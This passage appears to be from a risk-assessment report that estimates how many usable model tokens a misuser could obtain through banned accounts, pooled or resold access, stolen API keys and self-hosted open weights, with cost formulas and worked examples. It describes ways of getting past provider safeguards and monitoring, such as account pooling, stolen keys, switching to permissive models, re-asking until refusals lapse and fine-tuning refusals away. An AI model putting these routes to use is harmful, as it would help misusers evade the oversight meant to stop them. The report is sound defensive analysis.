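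Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) describes complaints from October 2026 by people who said they had lost their Anthropic accounts immediately after uploading Russian passports. One said he lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available, and had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Another had appealed without success. A user in Georgia published a letter from Anthropic's security team, which said that automated systems had detected signs of policy violations and that staff had confirmed them, but did not name the violation. Anthropic had not commented, and the reason for the bans was unclear, so they may have been justified. If a provider faces many such complaints, it may loosen its rules, which would raise *V*.

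Some misusers can also finish before a ban takes effect. If each request carries a 2 per cent chance of a ban, a person who needs five answers has a 90 per cent chance of getting all of them. Clymer and colleagues accept that a case like theirs is hard to make for harms that need few requests. Preventing such harms depends on whether the model refuses the first dangerous request, and the cost of a replacement account hardly matters.

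Slow repairs cause a similar difficulty. The developer in their example has a month to fix a safeguard that has stopped working. They consider this acceptable because, in one simulation, risk took three months to exceed the limit after a jailbreak that worked on every request became available. But they note that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause serious harm within days. The novice in the running case has 14 days and could finish before the safeguard is fixed. Unless the developer can show that it would fix a published jailbreak in less than 14 days, an assessor should assume that the jailbreak keeps working for the whole period.

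## Pooled, resold and stolen access

In the running case, the novice has so far had one account at a time, so the main obstacle has been the one-day wait for a replacement. Many real users avoid that wait by spreading their requests over many accounts, a practice called account pooling. Companies, state-linked hackers and criminals have all done this, and some operators sell pooled access to anyone who pays. To judge whether a misuser could do the same, an assessor needs to know how large these operations are, what they charge and who uses them.

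### Companies that copied models

The largest documented cases involve distillation, which is copying a model by training another on its answers. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids outsiders to distill Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected over 13 million, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

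These figures imply an average of about 670 exchanges per account. The running case assumes that an account yields 5 million usable tokens, which would match this average if each exchange used about 7,500 tokens. That is plausible, since a short question and answer uses far fewer tokens and a late step in an agent's run uses far more, but Anthropic gives no token counts that would confirm it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes larger campaigns. The table shows the minimum number of exchanges Anthropic counted and the accounts it linked to each company.

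| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | – |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

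Operators differed widely in how heavily they used each account. In ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, or about 56 per account, while Zhipu put about 770,000 exchanges through 273 accounts, or about 2,800 each. An operator with many accounts can use each one lightly, so a low average per account is not evidence that the provider closes accounts quickly.

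At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, that is about 3 billion tokens a day. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the company quickly moved its traffic to its second.

Google has seen similar campaigns against its own models. TechInformed reported in February 2026 that Google had disrupted one cluster of more than 100,000 prompts. The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes much larger campaigns. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some exceeded 100 million prompts and that the attackers used fraudulent accounts and stolen credentials. These figures show that a provider can receive a very large number of unwanted requests before it stops them, but they do not give a growth rate because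 they describe different campaigns.

Chinese laboratories are not the only ones involved. In February, Google (2026) attributed frequent copying attempts to private companies all over the world.

### State-linked groups and free allowances

Hackers who work for governments pool accounts too. In its May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a China-linked group had adopted software for combining accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The group targets governments, mainly in South and Southeast Asia. Another China-linked group tried to automate sign-ups for premium accounts. Google says that such groups want anonymous, high-volume access to the best models, and that they cut costs by abusing free trials. Google does not say how many accounts either group had or how many tokens they used.

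Free allowances also attract people with no link to a government. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 513 open-source projects that take the free use a company offers in its own app and make it available to other software. Of these projects, 93 per cent dated from 2026. The study traced 1,588 routes that the projects use to send requests to 64 AI services. On 304 of the routes (19.1 per cent), the software could choose or switch between accounts. The share of projects that could do this may be different, because one project can have many routes.

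For a pool of free accounts, the number of tokens is

*T* = *n* × *A* × *w*,

where *n* is the number of accounts, *A* is the allowance of each and *w* is the number of times it refills. The user's money does not appear in the formula, so a person with almost no funds could still have a budget. Free allowances can be small, however. One coding service gives 50 credits a month, and some trials end after a fixed number of answers.

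Hou and colleagues could read the terms of 62 services, and 58 of them explicitly prohibited at least one practice involved in pooling or reselling access, such as automated access, account sharing or resale itself. Only 35 restricted the use of several accounts or repeated claims on free offers. An assessor therefore should not assume that every service forbids pooling, or that those with a rule enforce it.

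The study counts software projects, which may have few users. The median project had one star, GitHub's mark of approval, and the ten most popular projects had 89 per cent of all the stars. Of 199 projects that the researchers could follow for three months after the month of their creation, 110 received no further changes. The study also does not cover what people did with the models' answers. It does show that someone who wants pooled access no longer has to write the software.

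### Stolen credentials

Customers' software connects to a provider with an API key, a secret code that the provider uses to identify whom to bill. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the owner's expense, without having an account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2026. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific.

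According to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026), the charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and totalled $1 million at some organisations. In the fastest case, a thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million (Markovic, 2026, *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*). That is about $2 per request. Even at $50 per million tokens, the price of GPT-6 Astra's output, $1 million buys 20 billion tokens. The novice's single account, with no bans and a limit of 1 million tokens a minute, would take the full 14 days to use them.

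With a stolen key, the money in the earlier formulas is the victim's. The rate limit and spending cap are also the victim's, and are usually much higher than a new customer's. A cap can still help if the victim sets one. At the pace of the eight-hour case, a $1,000 cap would have stopped the thief in about half a minute, and a $200,000 cap, the highest of Anthropic's standard caps, in about an hour and a half. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that several victims had never switched on the AI services that the intruders used, so they had no normal usage to compare with the bill. The Google report recommends spending caps and a quota for each model.

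Stolen keys can also last much longer than a day. According to Anthropic's September report, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A hacktivist who targeted European political parties and media ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Both periods are longer than the novice's 14 days.

These are individual incidents, and there is no reliable total for losses. Companies are more likely to call in investigators after a bill of $1 million than after one of $500, so Mandiant's cases probably overstate the typical theft. Techzine reports that decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. Sessions on a decoy don't use up anyone's tokens, so this figure counts attempts rather than successful thefts.

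### What resold access costs

Some thieves use the keys themselves and others supply resellers. Markovic describes a reseller that offers unlimited use of the most advanced models for about $60 a month, when a comparable subscription would cost $100 to $250. Google's researchers think the business can make a profit at that price only with stolen keys. The thief in the eight-hour case was one of the reseller's suppliers.

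Other sellers charge less. 龙, in *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese-language article about a *Financial Times* interview with Google's John Hultquist, reports discounts of up to 97 per cent. At that discount, $30,000 would buy access with a list price of $1 million. Some sellers also promise a free replacement if the provider bans the first account. In the running case, this would save the buyer $50 per replacement, though the buyer might still have to wait.

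At the prices above, a misuser with $30,000 could easily afford this route, but Mitchell reports that the average price of AI credentials on underground markets more than doubled in 2026 as demand grew. An assessor should therefore check the current price before assuming that a misuser can afford the route.

A buyer may not get what the seller advertises. The $60 service has announced several outages, probably because victims found the thefts and cancelled their keys. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic credentials. A novice who bought from this group would have had plenty of tokens, but not from the model they had paid for. An assessor who estimates the budget from resellers' prices should allow for some of the money going to fraud.

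### Whether the same methods would work for serious harm

Actors have obtained a huge number of answers for distillation despite bans, but mostly to harmless questions. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. By contrast, a single request for help with a weapon can look suspicious. Using more accounts does not make the model less likely to refuse such a request, so pooling raises the number of requests without raising the share that succeeds.

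The same companies met more resistance when they asked for something dangerous. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, the best protected of the models it tried. Its engineers were well funded and had hundreds of accounts, but Fable's safeguards spoiled much of the attempt and they gave up. They then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because Zhipu's staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

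Anthropic also found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some with military links, access to Claude in countries the company does not serve. Anthropic's classifier blocked the virus research proposal that first drew attention to the platform. Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about work on a dangerous virus, but only with two of Anthropic's weaker models, because classifiers on the stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judged this help to be mainly clerical. It does not allege that any of these scientists intended harm.

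But the classifiers let a customer of another reseller use Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. They allowed it because the proposal was about weakening a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous. The operator of the first platform regained access within days of being banned and began sending requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. A misuser who buys access through such a service could therefore get usable tokens from whichever model refuses least, and an assessor who looks at only one provider's safeguards would miss those tokens.

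Resale also weakens monitoring. The monitor that Brown and colleagues tested must link a person's requests to one stable identity. A reseller can put many customers on one account and spread one customer over several, so the provider may see only some of a misuser's requests, mixed with those of other customers. In the grant application case, the account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days.

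Crimes that involve only ordinary-looking requests need no jailbreak. A Chinese app company used resold access to run more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. Claude generated about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and each conversation looked like normal role-play. Hacking, much of which is dual use, falls between these crimes and those that do need a jailbreak. The hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates used stolen keys to access Claude and got enough help from it to break into real organisations.

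Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and they include only people it caught, so they do not show how common such misuse is. All the hacking involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed every time. This is some evidence that an actor who can steal ordinary access may still be unable to use a more tightly controlled model, though a more capable thief might succeed.

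Of the three actors described earlier, the state programme and the criminal group could clearly pool accounts, since organisations like them already do. The lone novice is harder to judge. Running hundreds of accounts takes organisation and some technical skill, and buying stolen access means dealing with criminals who may cheat an inexperienced customer. But the hacktivist was also a single person, and buying a subscription from a reseller requires little more than payment. An assessor should assume that a determined novice can buy resold access, but be less confident that they could build and maintain a large pool.

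### The running case with 100 accounts

Suppose the novice does manage to keep 100 accounts open at once. The other assumptions stay the same: each account yields 5 million usable tokens before a ban, a new one costs $50, and a replacement takes a day. With *n* accounts at once, the earlier replacement formula becomes

*T* = min[*M* / (*p* + *c* / *V*), *n* × *V* × *t* / *d*].

At 100 accounts a day and 5 million tokens per account, the novice would have time to use 7 billion tokens in 14 days. But the novice's $30,000 buys only about 2.9 billion, so the money would run out on the sixth day, after about 588 accounts. Nearly all of it would go on the accounts, and less than $600 on tokens.

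The novice would do just as well with fewer accounts. Money and time run out together at

*n* = *M* × *d* / [*t* × (*p* × *V* + *c*)],

which is about 42. Beyond that number, extra accounts only make the novice spend the money faster.

The 2.9 billion tokens are about 42 times what the novice could use with one account at a time, and about a seventh of what a single account would allow if the provider never banned it. They are enough for 58 complete runs of 50 million tokens, up from one run with one account at a time. The chance of at least one success rises from 5 per cent to about 95 per cent if each run has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, but is still under 6 per cent if each run has a 0.1 per cent chance.

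The result depends on assumptions that nobody has measured for serious misuse. The table changes one at a time.

| Change | What stops the novice | Usable tokens in 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | Money | 2.9 billion |
| A new account costs $100 | Money | 1.5 billion |
| A new account costs $5 | Replacement delay | 7 billion |
| Each account yields 500,000 tokens | Money | 300 million |
| The seller replaces banned accounts free | Replacement delay | 7 billion |
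| One ban closes all 100 accounts | Money | 30 million |

With free replacements, the novice would pay $5,000 for the first 100 accounts and $1,400 for tokens, leaving more than $23,000. A misuser with a quarter of the money could use as many tokens, so the assumed $30,000 budget would no longer limit token use.

A pool's yield depends heavily on whether the provider can tell that the accounts belong together, as the last row shows. If it can, the pool yields about 5 million tokens before the first ban, and the next pool costs another $5,000. The novice could afford six pools, or 30 million tokens, which is less than the 70 million available by using one account at a time. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one. It also requires some users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale. Alibaba's second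 pool shows that a rich operator can recover from losing a pool, but a novice who had spent $5,000 on accounts would find it much harder.

A reseller's subscription could give the novice a similar number of tokens for far less money. An agent that takes one step a minute and averages 100,000 tokens per step would use about 2 billion tokens in 14 days. If the $60 service really allowed unlimited use and stayed open, the novice could run that agent for $60. The novice also wouldn't have to manage any accounts, but would depend on the reseller to supply the advertised model and replace stolen keys as their owners cancelled them.

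## What limits a misuser who has the model's weights

People who run a model's weights themselves still need hardware, money, time and some skill, so their inference is limited even though the developer can't cap, watch or stop it. An assessor can estimate a budget for open weights by replacing the provider's price with the cost of the hardware.

### The price of a token on rented hardware

If a server costs *H* dollars an hour and processes *R* tokens a second, the price per token is the hourly price divided by the tokens processed in an hour:

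*p* = *H* / (3,600 × *R*)

For the running case, assume that a rented server costs $24 an hour and processes 5,000 tokens a second, counting everything the model reads and writes. That is 18 million tokens an hour, or $1.33 per million. The novice's $30,000 pays for 1,250 hours, in which the server would process 22.5 billion tokens. One server would take 52 days, so the novice would have to rent four at once to finish within 14 days.

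The total is again the smaller of what the money and the time allow:

*T* = min(*M* / *p*, *n* × 3,600 × *R* × *t*)

Here *n* is the number of servers the misuser can get at once and *t* is the time in hours. With only one server, the novice could use about 6 billion tokens in the 14 days and would have almost $22,000 left. A misuser can raise this limit by renting more machines, which is usually easier than persuading a provider to raise a rate limit.

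The novice pays $1.33 per million tokens, compared with AISI's average of $0.20 for hosted models, so the same budget would buy more tokens through a hosted account with a high spending cap and no bans. The advantage of having the weights is that no model provider can ban the novice. The 22.5 billion tokens are about 320 times what the novice could use through hosted accounts held one at a time and subject to bans, and nearly eight times what the pool of 100 accounts would provide.

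The formula assumes that the server always runs at full capacity. In the previous section's last example, the agent takes one step a minute and uses 6 million tokens an hour, a third of what the assumed server can process. If the novice runs one such agent per server, they pay $4 per million tokens. The table shows the effect of this and other changes.

| Change | Price per million tokens | Servers rented for 14 days | Tokens |
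|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.33 | 3.7 | 22.5 billion |
| Each server runs only one agent | $4.00 | 3.7 | 7.5 billion |
| Rent doubles | $2.67 | 1.9 | 11.3 billion |
| Better software doubles the speed | $0.67 | 3.7 | 45 billion |
| The novice can get only one server | $1.33 | 1 | 6 billion |

### Hardware for a leading open model

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, was the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 per cent on a test of command-line work, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and just behind Claude Opus 5.5. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 5.6 terabytes of memory. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes. That is still far too much for a home computer with a single consumer graphics card, as *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena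 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) points out.

According to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro runs on one server with eight Nvidia B300 graphics processors (GPUs), and its files are the same size as those of the previous version, Kimi K3. Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, measured the Kimi K3 files at 1.56 terabytes.

Rents for such a server vary widely. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 per GPU-hour on 28 November and the slightly older B200 at $9.52. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which compares more than 35 providers, has listed the B300 for as little as $3.51. Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for 32 older H100s. At these prices, 14 days would cost:

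| Hardware that can run Kimi K3 | Price used | Per hour | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s | EconoTimes | $86.80 | $29,165 |
| 8 B300s | GPUTable's lowest | $28.08 | $9,435 |
| 16 B200s | EconoTimes | $152.32 | $51,180 |
| 32 H100s | Hyperstack | $64.00 | $21,504 |

A misuser with $30,000 can therefore rent the hardware for one of the best open models for two weeks, though in some cases the money is barely enough. H100 prices also vary. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers paid an average of $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Renting 32 H100s for two weeks would cost about $29,500 at the first price and about $38,000 at the second.

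The other half of the formula is speed. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens a second per GPU on an agentic coding workload in August 2026, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. It puts the cost at $0.10 per million tokens, which implies about $2.19 per GPU-hour, the price for a very large cloud company. At EconoTimes' price of $10.85 per GPU-hour, the same speed gives $0.50 per million tokens. A server with eight B300s running at this speed would process about 59 billion tokens in 14 days. At GPUTable's lowest price, $30,000 would rent a little over three such servers for the same 14 days, enough to process about 187 billion tokens.

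These totals are 3 to 8 times the running case's 22.5 billion, mainly because eight GPUs at the measured speed would process about 48,700 tokens a second, rather than the 5,000 assumed in the running case. SemiAnalysis chose the best result at each speed from 15 configurations, and matching that result requires many simultaneous users. A novice who has never run a server would probably do much worse, but a criminal group with a competent engineer might come close. An assessor should also check which tokens are included in a published speed, since some tests count only the tokens a model writes.

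Setting up the model is easier than its size suggests. H100s are not on the official list of supported hardware for Kimi K3, but Hyperstack published a guide to running it on them. In the company's own test, the model was ready to use eleven minutes after the software started. The novice in the running case can follow instructions, so they could probably do the same. Downloading the files would take about three and a half hours at a gigabit per second. If the novice spent two days correcting mistakes on one server rented at $24 an hour, the wasted rent would be about $1,150.

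### Models that run on a home computer

Using a smaller model removes most of the cost. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) counts models with fewer than 30 billion parameters as low-compute. At 4 bits each, 30 billion parameters take up 15 gigabytes, which fits in the 24 gigabytes of memory on a gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090. The lowest rent GPUTable lists for that card is 6 cents an hour. At an assumed speed of 1,000 tokens a second, the card would process 1.2 billion tokens in 14 days of continuous use, for about $20.

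The $30,000 hardly matters to a misuser who is content with such a model, and one who already owns the card pays only for electricity. The model's ability limits them instead, and the TerminalBench audit found that extra time raises it only up to a point.

Some harms require only weak hardware. Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, took past cases of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and deepfakes and broke each one into the texts, images and recordings that an AI would have to produce. Puri then estimated the computation each campaign would need, using measurements on an Nvidia V100, an old data-centre GPU. Most would run on a single V100 or a powerful Apple desktop computer. Ten V100s, which Puri says would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand, would provide more computation than even the upper estimates require. These estimates cover only computation, and Puri acknowledges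 that models small enough for this hardware may not yet be good enough to carry out all the campaigns.

### Third-party hosts and checks on rented hardware

A misuser can use a large open model without running it themselves, because third-party hosts sell access by the token. These hosts also let total use keep growing when the developer runs short of computing power. Moonshot, for example, stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after announcing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

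Hosts spread the cost of a server over many customers, so someone who needs few tokens pays much less than they would to rent a whole one. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At those prices, a misuser who needs 60 answers of 1,000 tokens each would pay 60 cents for output, plus a small amount for input.

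Large runs can be cheap too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attack on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. The novice could buy about 650 runs with GLM-5.2 or 25,000 with DeepSeek. But DeepSeek got less far through the simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not among the strongest even when it came out, so the money would achieve less than the number of runs suggests.

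A misuser who can switch hosts after a ban has a larger budget. If each host closed an account after 5 million usable tokens, ten hosts would provide 50 million without any false identities. An assessor should therefore look at the most permissive host that would accept the misuser.

A company that rents out whole machines normally sees even less. It knows who paid, what they rented and for how long, but not what they asked the model. Ansari finds that a user can fine-tune the model to remove any control built into it, while controls on the platform can survive. One such control, a customer check, could stop a person on a sanctions list or a customer with a stolen card, and it gives investigators a name afterwards. But the novice has a genuine passport, and renting one eight-GPU server for two weeks looks much like what a small software company might do.

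Stricter checks would also have to cover many companies. Ansari cites an argument that capable open-weight models weaken control through cloud providers because people can run them in many places. People who use their own hardware avoid the checks, and Ansari rates no mechanism as adequate against a state that runs its own systems. Closer monitoring of what customers do on rented machines would catch more misuse, but it would intrude on legitimate customers' privacy.

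### Whether costly inference keeps weaker actors out

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that expensive inference could make open weights less dangerous. He considers a scenario in which developers stop training much larger models and get better results by using more computation on each task. Someone who downloads such a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay for inference. If inference takes 100 times as much computation as before, it makes up most of the total cost, so free weights are worth less to everyone, including misusers.

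The essay gives a rule of thumb for trading one kind of computation for the other:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Under this rule, a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 27 times as much at inference to match the stronger model, close to MIRI's estimate of 25. If a run with the stronger model costs $10, a run of equal quality with the weaker one costs about $270, and $30,000 buys 111 runs instead of 3,000. A gang that makes $5,000 from each victim would need 5.4 per cent of its runs to succeed to break even, instead of 0.2 per cent, which could make the business unprofitable. For a person with one target, 111 attempts might still be enough.

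*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), as revised in October, says that costly inference would only "somewhat" reduce the risks of open weights and that some risks could increase. If extra inference improves performance, more models can reach the level needed for a dangerous task, and a misuser with only a few such tasks can afford the extra inference. Ord's example is someone seeking information on how to get chemical or biological weapons.

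The usual reply to the original argument is that many harms need little inference. Another is that any cost barrier is temporary because small models keep improving. Using leaderboard results for more than 5,000 open models, Puri found that the model size needed to average 35 per cent on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. However, the best model on the leaderboard scored 52 per cent, so the finding shows how fast smaller models reach middling ability and is weaker evidence about the most dangerous abilities.

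An August 2025 analysis, listed in *Open-weight models* by the research group Epoch AI, found that models small enough to run on consumer GPUs trailed the best models by a year or less.

In a case from October 2026, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. A teenager with $300 could not afford one, but someone with $30,000 could pay for 30. Cost therefore protects best against people with very little money and against attacks that are worthwhile only in large numbers, and it offers little protection from a misuser like the one in the running case.

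### OpenAI's worst-case study

If a misuser can afford to run the weights, an assessor next needs to know what the model could do with its safeguards removed. OpenAI studied this before releasing two open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary with expertise in AI, good training software, data about the harmful field and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. This adversary could train the published model further but not build a similar one from scratch. The budget is at least 33 times the novice's. The study used the adversary's computation mainly for training rather than for longer runs.

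The researchers first rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Its scores on general benchmarks, such as a science test, held up. Then they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to search the web while answering specialist questions and to find errors that o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, had inserted into published laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises.

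Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests and with three open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at correcting protocols. In tests by SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity.

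OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. The study concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could already do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study also tested whether more inference would help by having several copies of the model answer each question and taking the most common answer. Adding copies did not improve the results on two of the biology tests. But this method misses correct answers that only a few copies find, and it is very different from letting an agent work for longer. The result fits the plateau on HealthBench but does not contradict AISI's later evidence that agents attack computers more successfully with larger budgets.

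The comparison with other open models may have overstated how much danger gpt-oss added, because the researchers gave only gpt-oss the harmful training, and the other models might also have improved with it. However, if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass such a comparison while the total risk keeps rising. An assessor should therefore also compare the model with a fixed level of danger, as OpenAI did with its High level.

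### Newer models and their lag behind closed ones

The open models of 2026 are much stronger, and some need little or no work to remove their refusals. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping an agent develop exploits, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison. GLM-5.2 did seem harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers overcame the refusals by asking again a few times. When someone misuses such models for cyber tasks, nearly all the tokens they pay for are usable.

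A misuser who can't get enough use of a closed model may wait for an equally capable open one. The table shows estimates of how long that takes.

| Source | What it compares | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open model | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
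| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first matched its score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open model was Amazon's Ergo. The 64-day and 93-day lags are relative to models the public can use, so the lag behind developers' unreleased models may be longer.

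The longer lag in cybersecurity may be partly deliberate. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from some of K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on the company's own exploit test from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent, according to PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. The model may therefore be more than three months behind at hacking, even though it is three months behind in general ability. Epoch AI based its cybersecurity estimate on a different model, GLM-5.3.

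Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

Open models' lag in cybersecurity has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for most of 2025. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. If the lag stays at six or seven months, a provider's bans might limit the novice to 70 million tokens on a newly dangerous model for about that long. After that, the novice could use billions of tokens on an open model of similar ability.

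### What changes after release

The price per token of running a given model can fall if hardware becomes cheaper or faster, or if programmers find better ways to use it. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, reports that the speed for one user rose from 118 to 370 tokens a second on the same 16 GPUs when a faster method drafted several tokens at a time for the main model to check. These speeds measure only how fast one user gets an answer, so the saving per token on a busy server may be smaller.

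If the cost falls by a factor *f* each year, the same money buys

*T*(*y*) = *T*(0) × *f*<sup>*y*</sup>

tokens after *y* years. With a threefold fall each year, assumed for illustration, the novice's 22.5 billion tokens would become about 200 billion after two years. The fall need not be steady. In the last week of November 2026, the rent for a B200 rose by 4.7 per cent while that for a B300 fell by 5.7 per cent.

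The cost of a given level of ability can fall much faster than this, because new models do the same work with less computation. Puri notes that OpenAI charged $120 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in early 2023, and that GPT-4.1, which is comparable on many benchmarks, costs about 15 times less. Because these savings come from new models, an assessor should not use them to predict the cost of running old weights. Once a better open model is available, withdrawing the earlier one would achieve little even if it were possible.

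The old weights can still become more dangerous before then. Someone may write better agent software, which works with models that are already public, or remove the refusals and share the result. Wallace and colleagues mention "uncensored" versions of many open models, so the novice doesn't need to know how to train one. A test at release therefore gives a lower bound on what people will eventually be able to do with the weights.

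Developers can best limit these risks before they publish the weights. Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did, so that a misuser would have to teach the model the missing skills instead of just removing its refusals. How well this works is uncertain. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological data in gpt-oss's early training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

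One developer's caution also has a limited effect on what misusers can get. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

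## Setting the assumed budget for each release mode

Estimates of prices, rate limits, bans and hardware costs become useful when an assessor combines them into one budget for each release mode. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the actor and the pathway to harm, and write down the actor's money, time and skill.
2. List the routes by which this actor could use the model under the planned release, such as one account, a series of accounts, a pool of accounts or downloaded weights.
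3. For each route, calculate how many usable tokens the money buys, including the cost of accounts or hardware.
4. Calculate how many usable tokens the actor could get in the time available, and take the smaller of the two totals.
5. Add a margin for inputs that nobody has measured.
6. Test the model at that budget. If this costs too much, test at a smaller budget and report the shortfall.
7. Name the events that would make the estimate out of date.

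The budget for a release mode is the largest total among the routes that the actor could realistically use.

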